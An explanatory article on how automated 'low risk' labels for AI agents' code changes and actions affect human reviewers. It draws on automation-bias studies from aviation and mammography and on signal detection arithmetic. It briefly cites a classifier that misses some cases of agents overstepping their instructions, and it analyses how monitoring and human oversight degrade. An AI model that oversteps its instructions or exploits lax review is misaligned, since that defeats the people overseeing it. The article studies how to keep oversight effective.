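# Automated safety labels and human review of changes made by AI agents

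## How a "probably safe" label can change a review

AI agents are language models that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps. They write and test code, run commands and move files. People still approve much of this work before it takes effect, but agents now produce more of it than anyone can read closely. One response is automated triage, in which a program sorts changes or actions by estimated risk, either before a person reviews them or instead of human review. When a person does review them, the program's rating is often on the screen before they start reading, and it may affect how carefully they read.

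In an ordinary case, an agent working on an online shop rewrites the login code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed code change that someone reviews before it is merged into the product. (Meta calls this a diff.) A checker scans the change and labels it "low risk". The reviewer who opens it has forty others waiting. The change has one fault, which is that old sessions stay logged in after a customer changes their password. Finding it takes perhaps ten minutes of reading.

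She might read the change as carefully as she would have without the label. She might skim it and never reach the session code. Or she might read every line, find the session code slightly odd, and approve it anyway because the checker found nothing.

Although the case is invented, some reviewers already use this kind of set-up. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), a survey of people who review AI-authored pull requests, 18 respondents (9%) used AI tools as pre-reviewers, second reviewers, triage aids or consistency checkers so that people could concentrate on design and risk. Real reviewers are also under pressure. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and Liu, 2026) compared early and late reviews by 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' code, and found 22% fewer inline comments in the late ones.

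### Terms, and three uses of one verdict

The login change has an advisory label, which means the reviewer sees the triage verdict but is still free, and formally required, to decide independently. Because the change is faulty, the label is also a false assurance. Scrutiny is the effort a reviewer puts into checking, which researchers measure by time, lines inspected, comments or faults found. The miss rate is the share of faulty or harmful items that a person or program lets through, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that the person or program flags. Prevalence is the share of all reviewed items that are faulty or harmful.

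Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's output instead of looking for and weighing evidence oneself. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows the aid's wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. A reviewer who sees a "low risk" label can make an omission error by never reaching the session code, or a commission error by noticing something odd there but deferring to the label.

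Complacency here means checking an automated system less than its real reliability and the stakes warrant. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, point out that the term implies a judgement of the operator, and that many errors attributed to complacency have other causes. For instance, a tool with many false alarms can use up its users' time and attention, so that they miss things even if they don't trust the tool at all. Calling a reviewer complacent also requires first working out how much checking the label warranted.

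Organisations put the same verdict to three uses:

- The label advises. The reviewer sees it, and her duties stay as they were.
- The label sets the depth of the review. A low-risk change gets one reviewer where others get two, or a quick look where others get a full reading.
- The label replaces the review. A low-risk change goes through with no person reading it. The auto mode of Claude Code, a coding agent, works this way for permission prompts, the agent's requests for a person's approval before it takes one action: as Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes, a classifier answers in the user's place.

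When a label determines how closely people review a change, or replaces their review, somebody has decided to reduce human scrutiny and can be asked to explain that decision. If reviewers check less carefully because of a label that is only advisory, nobody has decided that they should, and the records still show a full human review of every change.

A study of such labels needs to test separately whether reviewers inspect changes less, whether they miss more of the faults that the checker missed, and whether reviewer and checker together miss more faults than the reviewer alone. The first effect does not imply the second, because a reviewer can skim a sound change without missing anything. Nor does the second imply the third, because a reviewer can miss more of the faults the checker missed while the two together still catch more than the reviewer did alone.

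### Sensitivity and criterion

The result is the same whether a reviewer skims past the session code or reads it and lets it through. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of yes-or-no judgements under uncertainty, can be used to distinguish the two cases. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019) sets out the version for a person who works with a yes-or-no classifier.

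Suppose that reading a change leaves the reviewer with a level of suspicion, a single number. Faulty changes produce higher numbers on average, but the two bell curves overlap, so some sound changes look worse than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations, and it expresses how well she can tell good from bad. The criterion is the level of suspicion at which she stops approving. If H is the share of faulty changes she holds back, F the share of sound changes she holds back, and z the function that turns a share into a position on the standard bell curve, then

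d′ = z(H) − z(F)  and  c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where c is the criterion, measured from the midpoint between the curves. A higher c means that she wants more evidence before she objects.

In a hypothetical example, the reviewer catches 60% of faulty changes without a label and wrongly holds back 10% of sound ones, so her d′ is about 1.5. On changes labeled "low risk", she catches only 20% of faulty ones. If the label has changed only her criterion, her d′ is still 1.5, and she wrongly holds back just under 1% of sound changes because she is more willing to approve any change. If she still holds back 10% of sound changes, her d′ has dropped to about 0.4, which is close to guessing, most likely because she has stopped reading the changes.

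The criterion shift at least means that far fewer sound changes get stuck, while the loss of sensitivity only saves time. The two effects also need different remedies. Alberdi and colleagues treat reduced search and a raised threshold as separate causes of missed faults, and warn that a designer who prevents one may gain nothing if most of the errors come from the other. For example, having reviewers commit to a view before they see the verdict addresses reduced search but may leave the threshold unchanged.

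A recent experiment shows that people's criterion can shift without a significant change in their accuracy. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) gave 290 people in Britain sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. Some worked alone, while others saw recommendations that GPT-4 had generated beforehand and that were right 70% of the time. Neither overall accuracy nor sensitivity differed significantly between the groups. However, all three groups that saw recommendations needed less evidence to accept a theme than the people working alone, and their criterion (c) was lower by 0.19 to 0.34. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity, but their knowledge had no effect on the criterion.

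This study differs greatly from code review. The participants were lay people solving word puzzles, errors were common, and the shift was towards seeing a theme rather than towards approving a change. The shift was also modest compared with the one of about 1.1 in the invented example. The useful lesson is that an organisation that tracks only overall accuracy could fail to notice a change in its reviewers' standards.

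### How much relaxation a "safe" label earns

Some drop in scrutiny is reasonable, and it is possible to work out roughly how much. The following calculation is illustrative. It assumes a prevalence of 1%, which is invented, and borrows the checker's error rates from Anthropic, whose classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions and flagged 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Those rates concern an agent's actions, and a checker for code changes could do better or worse. For 10,000 items:

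| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checker marks it safe | 17 | 9,860 | 9,877 |
| Checker flags it | 83 | 40 | 123 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

About 1 in 580 items labeled "safe" is harmful (17 in 9,877), compared with 1 in 100 items before labeling and about two in three flagged items. A reviewer who gave every item equal attention would spend most of her day on items that are rarely harmful.

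The 1 in 580 figure is uncertain. It becomes about 1 in 110 if the prevalence is 5%. The 17% is also based on only 52 cases, and its 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%, which at 1% prevalence gives a range of 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 330. But the label cuts the odds of harm by the same factor at any prevalence, about 5.9 (0.996 divided by 0.17).

Douer and Meyer give the rule for turning those odds into a standard of evidence. A reviewer who wants the best result on average should object when her evidence is at least β times likelier to come from a faulty change than from a sound one, where

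β = (1 − P) / P × (cost of a needless objection) / (cost of a missed fault)

and P is the probability that the change is faulty. When the checker marks a change safe, P falls, so β rises. If a missed fault costs a hundred times as much as a needless objection, β is about 1 at a prevalence of 1%. With the "safe" label it is about 5.8. The reviewer should now want to see almost six times stronger evidence before she objects.

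Suppose that catching 60% of faults and holding back 10% of sound changes was the right balance for the invented reviewer without labels. If she moves her criterion by exactly the amount the formula recommends and her sensitivity stays the same, she will miss about 82% of the faults that the checker marked safe, even though she has done nothing wrong. Alberdi and colleagues call this normative reliance, meaning reliance that fits a correct decision process, and they include it among the causes of extra missed faults.

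This calculation does not justify skimming, because it assumes that she reads as much as before and only weighs what she finds differently. It also assumes that, among sound changes and among faulty ones taken separately, what she notices is independent of what the checker noticed. She also has to know the checker's error rates. A reviewer who sees only the words "low risk" cannot tell whether to raise her threshold sixfold or hardly at all. Nor does the same label justify the same standard for login code and a colour scheme, since a fault in login code is worse.

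### When the pair does worse than the person alone

Whether the checker makes review worse overall depends on how often reviewers miss the faults it flagged, as well as the faults it didn't. *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi, 2003) gives a formula for this for radiologists who read breast X-rays with a computer that highlights suspicious areas. The formula divides the faults into those the machine caught and those it missed, and weights the human miss rate in each group by the size of the group.

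Again with illustrative numbers: a reviewer alone misses 40% of faults. The checker misses 17%. With labels on the screen, she misses 80% of the faults labelled safe and 10% of the faults the checker flagged. The pair misses

0.17 × 0.8 + 0.83 × 0.1 = 21.9%

which is much better than 40%. But if the label had left her scrutiny of the "safe" pile unchanged, she would have missed only 40% of the faults in it, and the pair would have missed 0.17 × 0.4 + 0.83 × 0.1 = 15.1%. Out of 1,000 faulty changes, adding the checker saves 181, and the reviewer's reaction to the "safe" label gives away another 68 that she could have had. A manager who compares the new arrangement with the old one will see only the improvement.

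For the general case, write m for the checker's miss rate, h for the reviewer's miss rate alone, a for her miss rate on faults labelled safe and b for her miss rate on flagged faults. The label makes detection worse overall when

m × (a − h) > (1 − m) × (h − b)

The left side is what the pair loses through extra misses on the checker's mistakes, and the right side is what it gains through the flags. The condition cannot hold with the numbers above, because even if she approved every "safe" change unread, the pair would miss 25.3%, well under 40%. It can hold only if the checker is weaker (a miss rate above about 43%, if she behaves the same way) or the flags don't help, perhaps because most of them are false alarms and she has stopped reading them. If b is no lower than h, reviewing the "safe" changes any less carefully is a net loss.

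Labels can do the most harm to the results of the most careful reviewers. Someone who misses only 15% of faults when working alone, but falls into the same habits because of the labels, misses 21.9% with the checker.

The 15.1% benchmark assumes that a reviewer working without the label would find the faults the checker missed as easily as any others. Often she would not, because subtle faults are hard for both to find. If she would miss 60% of the faults that get past the checker, the benchmark rises to 18.5%, and the increase attributable to the label falls from 6.8 percentage points to 3.4. For the same reason, Strigini and colleagues warn against inferring the label's influence from raw records. Suppose a company finds that its reviewers miss 80% of faults labelled safe and 10% of flagged ones. The label may have swayed them, or the faults labelled safe may be harder ones that they would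 have missed anyway. Separating the two explanations requires comparable faults reviewed with and without the label, which in practice means an experiment.

In the paper's worked example, which uses made-up but realistic numbers, improving the machine helps most on difficult X-rays. On easy ones, the readers barely depend on the machine: they miss 18% of cancers when it fails and 14% when it succeeds. On difficult ones, they miss 90% and 40%. Easy cases make up nine tenths of the total, yet cutting the machine's miss rate tenfold on them lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%. The same improvement on the difficult cases lowers it to 17.1%. Both results assume that the readers don't relax further as the machine gets better, a possibility raised in the paper.

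### Why the word "advisory" matters in rules

An organisation that calls a label advisory is claiming that a person made the decision. Douer and Meyer propose a way to check such a claim. They measure the share of uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the system's output is known. The result is 1 if the person acts independently of the system and 0 if the output fully determines the action. They conclude from two laboratory experiments that when a system is far more capable than its user, the user will contribute little, whatever their formal role.

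Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, addresses a similar problem. Under the current wording, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must supply the system in a way that enables overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act's term for this tendency is automation bias, and the requirement applies in particular to systems that give people information or recommendations for their decisions, as advisory labels do. Overseers must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output. Automation bias is the only cognitive bias the Act mentions, and *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of singling it out.

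None of this applies yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Annex III does not list tools that triage code changes as such, so for most software teams Article 14 is more a model than a legal duty. It requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias and overrule the system, but it sets no limit on how many faults they may miss, and awareness may not reduce that number.

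## Flight simulations in which people knew the aid could be wrong

Long before anyone drafted the AI Act, psychologists were testing, mostly in simulated cockpits, whether it is enough for people to know that an aid can be wrong. Lisanne Bainbridge had described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). A designer automates a task because a machine does it better than a person, then asks a person to watch the machine and step in when it fails. The person has to monitor for long stretches, which people do badly, and handle rare emergencies with little practice.

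In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people who monitored instruments without an automated aid to people who had one and knew it could fail. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes the experiment in detail.

### Eighty students and a fallible aid

Eighty students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. Their main job was to keep a symbol lined up with a moving target using a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If the student didn't react to a gauge, it went back to normal after ten seconds. There were 100 of these events in all.

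Half of the students had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. The experimenters warned them that it could miss events or give wrong information, and told them that the gauges and the map were always right. The aid then failed 12 times. It gave no prompt for six events, and for six others it prompted an action that the instruments contradicted. The other students had only the instruments.

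When the aid gave no prompt, the students who had it missed 2.44 of the six events on average, or 41%. Students without it missed 0.18 of the same six, or 3%. When the aid prompted a wrong action, students followed the prompt an average of 3.92 times out of six, or 65%, and almost a quarter followed it all six times.

The students had understood the warning. Everyone with the aid remembered that the instruments were always accurate. On average, they guessed that the aid announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so they expected it to miss about three times as many as it did. They still missed 41% of the events it didn't announce. But every student with the aid got the warning, so the experiment can't show how much the warning helped, and students who hadn't heard it might have done even worse.

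Over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better than those without it:

| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 events on which it gave no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 events on which it prompted a wrong action | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Skitka gives the first and last rows. The middle two follow from the error counts, except that the 6.0 is what remains of the unaided students' total. (The unaided students probably look so good on the unprompted events because any button press counted as noticing one, while the 88 ordinary events required the right button.)

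With the aid, students gave about 11 more correct responses where it was right and about six fewer where it was wrong. If they behaved the same way at other failure rates, the aid would stop producing a net gain once it failed on roughly one event in five. That calculation treats all events as equally important, but in a real cockpit one missed warning can matter more than many correct button presses.

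Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, reports the same trade-off in air traffic control. People looking for aircraft on conflicting paths with an aid were more accurate than unaided people when the aid was right, and made more errors when it was wrong.

### Not looking, or looking and siding with the aid

A student who follows a wrong instruction may not have checked the gauges, or may have checked them and trusted the aid more. To tell these cases apart, Skitka tried having 200 other students answer questionnaires. In one scenario, a cockpit computer reports that engine 1 is on fire while the gauges show that engine 2 is failing. The students knew how reliable each source was and had to choose which engine to shut down. The other scenarios involved an overheating car and a nuclear reactor.

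When participants could easily see both the gauges and the computer, they no longer preferred the computer. On a scale from −1 (always follow the gauges) to +1 (always follow the computer), the averages were 0.01, −0.01 and 0.04. A source's reliability mattered much more than whether it was a computer. Skitka concluded that the students in the simulator had followed wrong instructions mainly because they acted before looking at the instruments.

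In the car and reactor scenarios, one source reported trouble and the other reported none. Students tended to side with whichever source reported trouble, sometimes even when it was the less reliable one. In the reactor scenario, they leaned towards the computer by 0.36 when the computer indicated that a shutdown was needed, and towards the gauges by 0.38 when the gauges did.

This is fairly good news for advisory labels. A reviewer who has found a clear fault in the session code will probably not dismiss it because of a "low risk" label. The bigger danger is that she never reads far enough to find it. However, a fault in code is rarely as clear as a gauge in the red, and the students were less cautious when caution had a downside. In the car scenario, they no longer leaned towards stopping when that meant pulling over in an unsafe part of town. A reviewer might also hesitate to act on a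 fault if doing so would hold up a colleague's release.

### A second person, training and the word "Verify"

Skitka's next experiment tested some remedies on 144 students, with 48 working alone and 96 in pairs. The aid again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions. Some students learned in training that they could check the aid's instructions against the instruments, and others learned that they had to. A third group also learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. Half the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction.

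None of this significantly reduced omission errors. Students missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events on average, or 31%. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, but it could have detected a large one. If two people each missed 31% of events independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, and the pairs missed far more than that. However, the second student also had multiplication problems to solve, which is perhaps similar to a second reviewer having her own work to do.

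Commission errors were easier to reduce. Students who had learned about the two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those told they could check and 3.31 for those told they must. Neither the "Verify" prompt nor the second person had a significant effect.

The most effective training made people more careful about following the aid's instructions but no better at noticing problems it had missed. A false "safe" label mainly increases the risk that people will miss a problem, so the kind of awareness that Article 14 requires may do little to prevent such omissions.

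### Professional pilots

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes trials in which pilots flew from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a simulator with displays much like a Boeing 747-400's. During preparation, the experimenters reminded them that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When the warning system then gave a false fire message, virtually all the pilots shut down an engine. The same pilots answered on a questionnaire afterwards that this message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

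Mosier, Skitka and colleagues also found that pilots, when explaining their decisions, were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. This is a problem for any organisation that checks on its reviewers by asking them, because a reviewer may sincerely report that she looked at the session code when she didn't.

More experience does not seem to solve the problem either. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites Mosier's finding that experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors.

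Making people answer for their decisions has mixed results. Mosier and colleagues told some pilots that they would be accountable, but this made no significant difference to their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association among students and commercial pilots. But conscientious people may feel more accountable and also check more, in which case a company can't make people check more by holding them accountable. However, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in *Accountability and automation bias* (2000) that students made fewer errors when the experimenters held them accountable for their accuracy or overall performance.

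### How much checking would have been right

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh showed in 1993 that the pattern of an aid's failures, as well as their number, can affect how well people detect them. Their participants handled several flight tasks at once, one of which was automated. The automation's reliability stayed constant for some people and varied for others. After about 20 minutes, people with constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures, which the researchers called "complacency". When people only had to monitor the system, they detected failures very efficiently, whether its reliability was constant or varied.

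The last result suggests that boredom was only part of the problem. People neglected the automated task when other tasks needed their attention, and they had little reason to return to it when the aid was consistently reliable.

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 to calling this complacency. A person with several displays to watch can't look at all of them at once, so even an ideal observer will miss some events, and missed events alone don't show complacency. A researcher has to work out how often an ideal observer would look and then show that the person looked less often. Like Alberdi and colleagues, Moray and Inagaki also objected to the blame that the word implies, in a passage that Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes.

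Skitka's gauges can illustrate the objection. In each event, a gauge stayed in the red for ten seconds, so someone who looked at it every ten seconds would catch every event. Someone who looked every 17 seconds would catch 10 in 17 and miss 41%, which matches the miss rate of students with the aid. (This assumes evenly spaced glances and ignores the waypoints.) The aid failed to announce only six events in about 67 minutes, or one every 11 minutes. Looking every ten seconds takes about 67 glances per unannounced event, compared with 39 for looking every 17 seconds. Whether the other 28 glances are worthwhile depends on how bad it is to miss an event and how bad it is to look away from the target, and Skitka's report has no estimate of either.

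One of her results does make the students' behaviour look less than ideal. If they looked at the gauges less to concentrate on the joystick task, they should have done better at it, but their tracking was not significantly better than that of the students without the aid. They also found the experiment just as difficult, so looking less doesn't seem to have helped them much.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* provides the kind of standard that Moray and Inagaki asked for. It assigns a penalty to each way of dividing attention in a simulated flight with one automated task. In the model, the best way to divide attention is the same however reliable the automation is. Applied to existing data, the model gave higher penalties to the monitoring of people with constant, highly reliable automation.

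Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey gave a broader reply in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), a review of the experiments. They accept that monitoring counts as complacent only when it falls below some standard, and add that the lapse should have an observable consequence, such as a missed failure. They cite process-control experiments by Manzey's group that meet the first condition, because the researchers knew exactly which readings a person needed to check before accepting the aid's diagnosis. Many participants in those experiments did not check all the necessary readings.

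Parasuraman and Manzey argue that complacency and automation bias overlap, and that attention is central to both. People with several things to do shift attention away from the automated task. Usually nothing goes wrong, which encourages them to shift more of it, until they notice a failure and return their attention to the task. Attention can also lapse while a person is looking at a contradictory reading, so that they don't take it in. Parasuraman and Manzey found these effects in experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove them.

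The dispute over the word matters less to an organisation than to the person it might blame. If reviewers divide their time sensibly and still miss too many faults, telling them off will not help, and the organisation needs to give them more time or fewer changes to review.

### Reliance and compliance

A warning and a "safe" label are meant to produce opposite responses, and people can trust one more than the other. Meyer, in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the system raises an alarm, from reliance, which is relaxing when the system is silent or indicates that all is well. A reviewer who investigates a flagged change is complying, and one who skims a change because it is labeled "low risk" is relying. So is a radiologist who passes quickly over an area that the computer left unmarked.

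Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler, in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, measure both as shifts in the criterion. Reliance is

c (after an all-clear) − c (with no cue)

so the invented reviewer whose criterion rose by about 1.1 when she saw a "low risk" label had a reliance of about 1.1. Compliance is the opposite shift, from the level with no cue down to the level after an alarm.

In theory, reliance should depend only on how often the all-clear is right, and compliance only on how often the alarm is right. To test this, Wiczorek and colleagues showed 60 students blurred grids of nine digits and asked whether each contained a 3, which half of them did. In some rounds, a red alarm or green all-clear first indicated whether there was a 3. In two of the groups, the all-clear was right 90% of the time. The group whose alarms were right 95% of the time relied on the all-clear, but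 the group whose alarms were right only 75% of the time showed no reliance on it.

So false alarms made people distrust the all-clear as well. If reviewers react the same way, a team that tunes its checker to raise fewer false alarms will also make them relax more when they see a "safe" label, even if the labels are no more accurate than before. The experiment differs from code review because targets were common and students found out after every grid whether they had been right, which reviewers rarely do. The groups were also small.

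The students also trusted the cues too little overall. In the two groups with the most accurate cues, a student who always obeyed them would have had a sensitivity (d′) of 3.03. The students averaged 2.05 in the first round with cues and 2.39 in the second, compared with 0.88 and 1.18 in the rounds without them. They had no competing task and nothing to gain by looking away, which may be why this looks like the reverse of what happened in the flight simulator. When people had no competing task, Parasuraman and colleagues found no effect of constant reliability either.

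Where a label appears may also matter. In *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings*, students kept responding to a warning that carried no valid information, and found it especially hard to ignore when it was built into the display they were judging. A "low risk" badge inside the code view could likewise be harder to ignore than one on a separate page, although the study did not involve reading code.

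### From gauges to code

The 41% and the 3% are a poor guide to how many faults a code reviewer would miss. Skitka's students had perfect instruments that they could read at a glance, and without an aid they noticed nearly everything. Reviewers miss plenty of faults even without a label, so a label has less good checking to displace. Code also stays on the screen, whereas a gauge was back to normal after ten seconds. A reviewer is short of time, but her other changes wait in a queue while she reads, so she doesn't have to watch two things at once. The attention account may therefore fit her less well.

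Other differences suggest that overreliance could be worse in code review. Checking a gauge took the students about a second, while finding the fault in the login change takes ten minutes, so the reviewer saves far more time by relying on the label. The students' aid also failed on 12 of 100 events within about an hour. A good checker might mislabel one change in several hundred, so a reviewer could go weeks without seeing it fail. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right about how complacency builds up, it should grow under these conditions.

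Software teams can learn more from the failed remedies than from the error rates. Skitka tested something very close to a line under the label reading "advisory only, please verify". It didn't measurably help the participants, even though their checks were easier than reviewing code and they had just been told that the aid could be wrong. Such a line might work better on professional programmers, but a team that is counting on it should test it with faults that the checker has labelled safe.

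## Radiologists and images the computer marked as normal

Researchers have run this kind of test on radiologists, whose work is closer to code review than flying is. A radiologist in a breast screening programme searches for something rare, often with a program's assessment already on hand. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the job as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which have no signs of cancer. No instrument immediately shows whether the radiologist is right. That becomes clear later, when a biopsy confirms a cancer or a woman develops one that the screening missed, much as a fault in merged code may only be noticed when something breaks.

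The older programs for this job, known as computer-aided detection (CAD), mark areas that may need a closer look. A radiologist can easily assume that unmarked areas are normal, though the programs don't label them that way.

### Cancers without a mark

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how often people miss a cancer that the program has also missed. An earlier British trial had tested 50 readers with and without a CAD program and found no significant difference in the share of cancers they caught. But the trial included few cancers that the program had missed, so the researchers put together a set with many more. It had mammograms from 60 women, 30 of whom had cancer. Of the 30 cancer cases, the program had marked 10 correctly, marked only the wrong places in 11, and marked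 nothing in 9.

Twenty radiologists, radiographers and a breast clinician from the earlier trial, all active in screening, read the new set with the program's marks on a printout. The researchers told them to look at the films in the normal way before looking at the marks. The readers decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. They recalled only 52% of the women with cancer, compared with 76% in the earlier trial. To find out whether the images were simply hard to read, the researchers gave the same set to 19 other readers without any marks. This group recalled 68% of the women with cancer.

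| Share of correct decisions | With the program's output | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 81% | 90% |
| 11 cancers with marks only in the wrong places | 53% | 66% |
| 9 cancers with no marks | 21% | 46% |
| 12 normal cases with marks | 92% | 87% |
| 18 normal cases with no marks | 94% | 88% |

The drop from 46% to 21% probably overstates the effect of a missing mark. The researchers added the second group after seeing the first group's results, so they couldn't assign readers to the groups at random. The first group also did 9 percentage points worse on the cancers that the program had marked correctly, where the marks should have helped. That difference was not statistically significant, but if it reflects a difference between the groups, the effect of a missing mark is closer to 16 points than 25.

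Some of the cancers were also probably invisible. Six senior readers looked at the images again, knowing where each cancer was, and the researchers used their answers to class six of the 30 as undetectable. Excluding those six, readers caught 33% of the unmarked cancers with the program's output and 54% without it. The difference was still highly significant.

For images with no marks, a rough signal detection calculation suggests that readers who had the program's output mostly wanted more evidence before recalling a woman, and did not simply stop looking. Using the percentages in the table, the criterion (c) was about 0.64 without the output and 1.18 with it, while sensitivity (d′) was 1.07 and 0.75. On these figures, the readers with the program seem to have both required more evidence and looked less carefully. But if the four undetectable cancers among these images count as normal cases,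 d′ is about 1.1 in both groups, and the criterion still differs by more than half a point. The calculation pools the readers and relies on rounded percentages.

Alberdi and colleagues thought it plausible that some readers stopped searching early and that others found something odd but dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it. Later laboratory work also points to both explanations. In one experiment in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, people were more likely to mistake a cancer for a benign lump when the program's cue was wrong, so they had found the lump.

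The readers had some reason to find a lack of marks reassuring. In each 60-case set of the earlier trial, only one or two cancers had no marks, along with 6 to 11 normal cases, so between 1 in 12 and 1 in 4 unmarked cases were cancers. In the new set, 1 in 3 were. Nobody told the readers about the change, and four of the ten who returned a questionnaire believed that the program had missed the same proportion of cancers as before. Five found its marks more useful than in the earlier trial because there were fewer distracting ones.

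This is a risk when someone updates a checker or uses it on a new kind of code. Reviewers base their trust on the old error rate, and they may keep trusting the checker just as much after that rate has changed.

### Which readers gained and which lost

The earlier trial found no effect, which is puzzling if missing marks do so much harm. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues reanalysed its data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (2013). All 50 readers in the trial had judged the same 180 cases with and without the program. The researchers measured each reader's unaided ability as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of normal cases recalled, and each cancer's difficulty as the share of readers who missed it without the program.

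The 44 readers with lower scores caught 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers when they used the program. With the program, the six best readers caught 14.5 points fewer of the 15 difficult cancers (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7), or about two more missed cancers per reader. The program had correctly marked 37 of the easier cancers but only 4 of the difficult ones.

The 14.5 figure comes from six people and about 90 decisions, and the researchers chose the cut-offs after seeing the pattern. It may also reflect regression to the mean. If some of the six ranked as "best" partly because they were lucky without the program, they would have done worse the second time anyway. Povyakalo and colleagues doubted that this mattered much. An earlier paper, *CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008), avoided the problem by ranking readers on their average performance with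 and without the program. It still found that the top 10 to 20% did worse with the program on moderately difficult cancers, even ones that the program had marked correctly.

The 2008 analysis also looked at what readers marked on their report forms, not just whom they recalled. With the program, readers marked 1.6 percentage points more of the cancerous areas that it had marked correctly, and 4.7 points fewer of the other cancerous areas. On average, the two effects roughly cancelled out. This 4.7-point drop is far smaller than the 25-point difference in the 2004 study. Because the 2008 analysis compared the same readers with and without the program, its figure may be a better guide to how readers behave when the program is working as usual.

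Studies of CAD in real clinics have had equally mixed results. Alberdi and colleagues cite some that found more cancers with the program, others that found almost no effect, and a 2007 study by Fenton and colleagues that linked it to less accurate readings, with more false alarms. Fierce Healthcare's *CAD has little effect on radiologists' diagnoses* reports that CAD use in screening still rose from 39% to 74% between 2004 and 2008. Among Medicare patients, researchers associated it with earlier detection but more false positives. Studies like these count total detections and false alarms, so a gain in detecting marked cancers could easily hide a loss in detecting unmarked ones.

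### An explicit "normal"

A "low risk" label on a code change is more direct than a missing mark. Its nearest equivalent is in an experiment by Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions at least a month apart and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. Half of the patients had lung cancer. The first session used no AI. In the other three, each image was labeled "Normal" or "Abnormal", and the experimenter also read the label aloud.

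One of the researchers, not a real AI system, chose the "AI" results, falsely marking four cancers "Normal" and eight healthy patients "Abnormal". In one session, the radiologists were told that the AI result would not be kept on file. In the other two, they were told that it would be, and in the last of these a box also outlined the suspicious area on every "Abnormal" image.

| | Cancers missed, of the 4 labelled "Normal" | Needless follow-ups, of the 8 labelled "Abnormal" |
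|---|---|---|
| No AI result | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Result kept on file | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Result kept, with boxes | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Unlike in the 2004 study, the same radiologists read the same images with and without the AI result, and they almost never missed these four cancers without it. So the false "Normal" almost certainly caused misses. How many it caused is much less clear, because the analysis covers only five radiologists (the sixth saw through the cover story), who together made 20 decisions per session on the four cancers. The 95% interval for the 33.0% runs from 21.5% to 46.9%.

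Radiologists were more likely to go along with a false "Abnormal" when the AI's result was kept on file (p = 0.03). The difference for a false "Normal" was in the same direction but not significant (p = 0.13). Bernstein and colleagues suggest that agreeing with the AI seems legally safer when its result is on record. Nobody could sue these radiologists over an experiment, so the effect might be larger in a hospital. A code reviewer is in a similar position if the checker's label stays attached to the pull request. If she holds up a "low risk" change, her disagreement is on record, and if she approves it and it breaks something, she can point to the label.

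The boxes seem to have reduced misses on images labelled "Normal", even though those images had no boxes. The researchers guess that the boxes saved the radiologists effort on the abnormal images, leaving more for the rest. But the session with boxes always came last, so the radiologists may just have improved with practice.

### Experience

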